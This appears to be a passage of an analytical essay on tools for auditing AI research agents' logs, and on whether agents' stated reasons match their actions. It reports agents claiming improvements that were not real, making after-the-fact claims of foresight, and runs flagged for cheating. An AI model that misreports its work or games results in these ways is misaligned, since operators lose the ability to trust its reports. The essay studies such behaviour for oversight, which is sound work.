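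Six participants then used Atlas in their own research for about a week. One had concluded from a chat summary that an experiment had succeeded, then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the dataset the experiment needed. Another found the ruled-out paths the most useful part of the tool. Two others looked for the reasoning behind the branches and found only the sequence of steps. Suh and colleagues suggest that future versions record the criteria behind each decision as well as the choice.

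### Did people understand the run better?

We can't settle this with the main study because it measured only participants' perceptions. Participants rated statements such as "I could tell why the agent made the choices it made", and nobody compared their explanations with a known answer. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are subjective and don't establish that people verified the work more accurately. They also report no check on whether the displayed reasons were faithful. In one review task, participants judged whether the agent's reasoning for a decision was sound, but this doesn't test whether the reasoning was faithful.

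In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people factual questions with known answers about research agents' runs, such as how an agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. People answered 93 per cent correctly with the new interface and 80 per cent with an older viewer, and they were 38 per cent faster with the new one. The sample was small, and one score of 50 per cent with the older viewer accounts for some of the gap. Atlas would probably also help people find out what happened in a run, but the study did not test whether people could tell why an agent took a direction.

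A clear display may also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked twelve people to judge whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. A new interface linked the agent's steps to a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Accuracy was 77 per cent with it and 73 per cent without it, which is not a meaningful difference in such a small study. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 without it.

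In an earlier round, the same team tried three kinds of summary. People recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, the closest of the three to Atlas's tree, and 65 per cent with a checklist, although the tasks differed between designs. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A tree full of sensible-sounding reasons could easily lead people to accept wrong answers in the same way. However, Atlas also shows the paths the agent didn't take, which participants in that study had asked for.

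A better test of Atlas would use decisions whose causes the researchers already know from replays. They could ask each reader what the agent would have chosen if the options had come in another order, or if the result it cited had been missing. If the tree helps readers understand the choice, they should predict the replays more accurately with it than with the chat transcript. If only their confidence rises, the tree has made the choice feel explained without improving their understanding of it.

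### How Open-Endedness Bench checks words against actions

The twelve developers whom Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, interviewed about coding agents doubted the agents' own summaries and preferred records based on observable actions. Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, follow a similar principle. Their tool reads a log without knowing the right answer or the final score, and turns it into a graph that connects the agent's statements to the actions that tested them. It does this in four stages:

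1. Code converts the log into a standard format. It marks whether each step acts on the system under study, works on the agent's own files or submits a result, and it stores the task's evaluation rules.
2. A language model reads the log five steps at a time and writes cards. Some describe actions, such as checking an expectation or revising earlier work. Others describe statements, such as beliefs, predictions and questions. Each card must quote its step exactly, and code discards any card whose quotation isn't there.
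3. The model answers narrow questions about the cards, such as whether a check tests a particular prediction. It answers each question three times independently, and the majority answer counts.
4. Code joins the cards into a graph. Every statement starts as untested and becomes supported or contradicted when a check returns a result.

In the weekend example, "the optimiser is the bottleneck" would become one card and the training run with new optimiser settings another. Stage three would link them. If the error fell, the graph would mark the statement as supported. The statement would remain untested if the agent just wrote more arguments for blaming the optimiser, because only evidence from an executed action can support or refute it.

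The exact quotations also protect against claims of foresight made after the result. Suppose the optimiser run fails, and at step 60 the agent writes that it had expected this from the start. The tool dates a prediction by the step where its text first appears, so if no earlier step contains this one, the tool dates it to step 60, after the failure. This works only if the scaffold writes the log and the agent can't alter it. The date also shows only when the agent wrote the prediction, and the agent may have ignored it afterwards.

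Most scores are the share of opportunities the agent took. In one run, 33 of 59 checks changed the status of a stated idea. The agent also read and judged the results of 30 of its 62 experiments without later withdrawing its judgement. The run's score for experiments is 0.52, the average of these two shares (0.56 and 0.48). A measure with fewer than five opportunities doesn't count towards a score.

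Since a language model writes and links the cards, the graph can be wrong even when every quotation is exact. Shi and colleagues note that the quotation check establishes only that the quoted text was present. They also report that the tool's cheating score flagged 10 of the 11 runs that independent auditors had identified as cheating. That result is encouraging, but it doesn't test whether the tool links statements to the right experiments.

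When the same model scored a record twice, the scores differed by a median of only 0.04. The tool is much less consistent when scoring whether an agent refines an old idea or tests a new one, the habit closest to choosing a direction. On that measure, two scorings of the same record differed by 0.13 on average, nearly as much as the 0.15 difference between records from different agent models. An operator therefore can't conclude much from a single run's score on that measure.

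### Claimed improvements in 119 runs

Shi and colleagues applied the tool to 119 existing runs on 12 tasks. In 91 runs, an agent trained a small language model to do better on a test. Another 20 were about chip design, and in the remaining 8 the agent tried to beat the nanoGPT speedrun, a speed record for training a small model. Many experiments in the chip and speedrun runs had a logged result that Shi and colleagues could compare with the agent's own verdict.

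| The agent's verdict | Really beat the run's best: speedrun | Really beat the run's best: chip design | A later experiment built on it: speedrun | A later experiment built on it: chip design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 29% | 91% | 52% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| None stated | 3% | 31% | 33% | 51% |

Only 16 to 29 per cent of the claimed improvements were real. On the chip tasks, experiments that agents called improvements beat the previous best no more often than experiments they said nothing about. In the speedrun, repeating an identical setup changed the result more than most deliberate changes did, so agents often mistook noise for progress. Of the 324 follow-up experiments in the speedrun, 194 built on a gain that wasn't real.

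These figures also help to distinguish an unsound reason from an unfaithful one. Suppose a speedrun agent writes that it is extending a new training schedule because it improved the result. About five in six such claims of improvement were false, so the reason is probably unsound. It could still be faithful, because agents built on 91 per cent of the results they had read as improvements and only 20 per cent of those they had read as failures. On the chip tasks, agents built on 52 per cent of perceived improvements and 60 per cent of perceived failures, so "because it improved the result" would be a poor general explanation of what they chose to build on.

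Even the speedrun pattern doesn't prove that the verdicts caused the choices, because the measured score may have led to both the verdict and the next experiment. An operator could test this by keeping the score in the log, changing the agent's verdict on it, and resampling the next proposal.

### Habits of the model and gaps in the record

Shi and colleagues also measured six research habits in the 91 language-model training runs. The agent's model explained a median of 43 per cent of the variation between runs, and the task explained 7 per cent. For the habit of stating a hypothesis before testing it, the figures were 59 and 2 per cent. These results are some reason to suspect the model before the task when an agent keeps favouring one kind of direction.

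The gap probably exaggerates the model's role. When Shi and colleagues shuffled the model labels, the model still appeared to explain between 13 and 35 per cent of the variation, depending on the habit. In all six tasks, agents trained the same small model for different tests, so the tasks may not have differed enough to change how the agents worked. The analysis also had no separate factor for the scaffold, so if different models ran in different scaffolds, the scaffold's influence would count as the model's.

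Some of the differences may come from the logs themselves. Models whose logs omit their reasoning score low on the experiment measure, because the tool counts every experiment but can't find the question each one was meant to answer. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.08 on this measure and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.51, although Opus 5 had the highest score for basing its claims on evidence. Opus 5 also stated only 2 per cent of its ideas before testing them, compared with 43 per cent for GPT-5.5. Opus 5 may rarely form hypotheses before testing, or it may form hypotheses that don't appear in the log. The tool can't distinguish unwritten reasoning from reasoning that didn't occur, so an operator comparing two agents should first check that both logs include the agents' reasoning.

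For this reason, Shi and colleagues compared successful and unsuccessful runs by their actions alone. On nine of ten tasks, the best run tested more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did. On the chip tasks, fourth and later attempts at the same idea took up 36 per cent of the experiments but produced 10 per cent of the real gains. An operator could use counts like these to find where an agent stayed with a direction after it had stopped producing gains, without relying on anything the agent wrote, but the counts wouldn't explain why it stayed.

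### Making the analyst's steps checkable

Operators can also ask a coding agent to analyse the logs, but then they must trust a second agent's account of the first. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that coding agents may misread data, make unjustified assumptions or pick convenient examples, and that none of this shows in the final report. Transluce, which builds tools for studying AI behaviour, has the agent write its analysis as a plan that a person can inspect and approve before the language-model steps run.

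A plan has query steps and reading steps. Query steps filter, group or count records. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes them as deterministic, so the same query on the same data gives the same result. In reading steps, a language model examines the selected records and cites the passages behind its claims. In a demonstration, a query selected up to 200 successful runs from a software benchmark. GPT-5.5 then rated each run from 1 to 10 for signs of cheating and explained the rating with citations.

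The same method would suit a study of abandoned directions. One step could select every turn in which the agent ruled out a direction. A model could then read the log up to each of those turns and judge whether the agent had tested the direction, and a final query could count the judgments. If the count showed that the agent had dropped 30 of 40 directions untested (invented figures), a reviewer could check what the model had counted as a test and read the 30 cases.

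A citation trail can still break between steps. Transluce notes that a step can cite only the items it received directly, so a summary of earlier summaries can't cite the original log. Users can also have plans approved automatically, in which case perhaps nobody reviewed the method.

### When words and actions agree

Because a log contains only one version of each decision, all these tools can show that a stated reason conflicts with the agent's actions, but not that a reason consistent with those actions caused the choice. In the weekend example, four invented entries would support quite different conclusions:

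| Stated reason for choosing A | What the log shows | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A's pilot run succeeded | The pilot crashed | No success caused the choice, though a mistaken belief in one might have |
| A's pilot run succeeded | The pilot finished after the choice | The result can't have caused the choice |
| A costs less than B | B needed less computing time in the agent's own estimates | The reason is wrong on the agent's own figures, but a misreading could still have caused the choice |
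| The error curve was jumpy | The curve was jumpy, and the agent then changed the optimiser | The reason is consistent, but list order may have decided the choice |

Passing a consistency check is often weak evidence that a reason is faithful, because an unfaithful reason can pass too. The agent can see the curve and the scores when it writes its reason, so it can easily mention something true. Suppose an operator gives a reason a 50 per cent chance of being faithful, and that 95 per cent of faithful reasons and 85 per cent of unfaithful ones would pass the check (invented figures). A pass raises the probability that the reason is faithful to only 53 per cent, while a failure lowers it to 25 per cent.

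Checking many decisions is more informative than checking one. If an agent often cites cost but rarely chooses the cheaper direction, cost is a poor explanation of its choices overall. If it usually chooses the cheaper direction, cost may still not be the real cause, because the agent may be choosing familiar methods that also happen to be cheaper.

To separate the effect of cost from that of familiarity, the operator has to change one of them and rerun the decision. Atlas and Open-Endedness Bench can help the operator choose which decision to rerun. Atlas's tree lists decisions with recorded alternatives, and Open-Endedness Bench can identify those where the agent relied on an untested claim. Yan and colleagues designed VibeTrace for steering coding agents. It lets a user return to an earlier step of a run, give a correction and continue from there. An operator could use the same kind of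 branch to replay a choice many times, with and without the stated reason.
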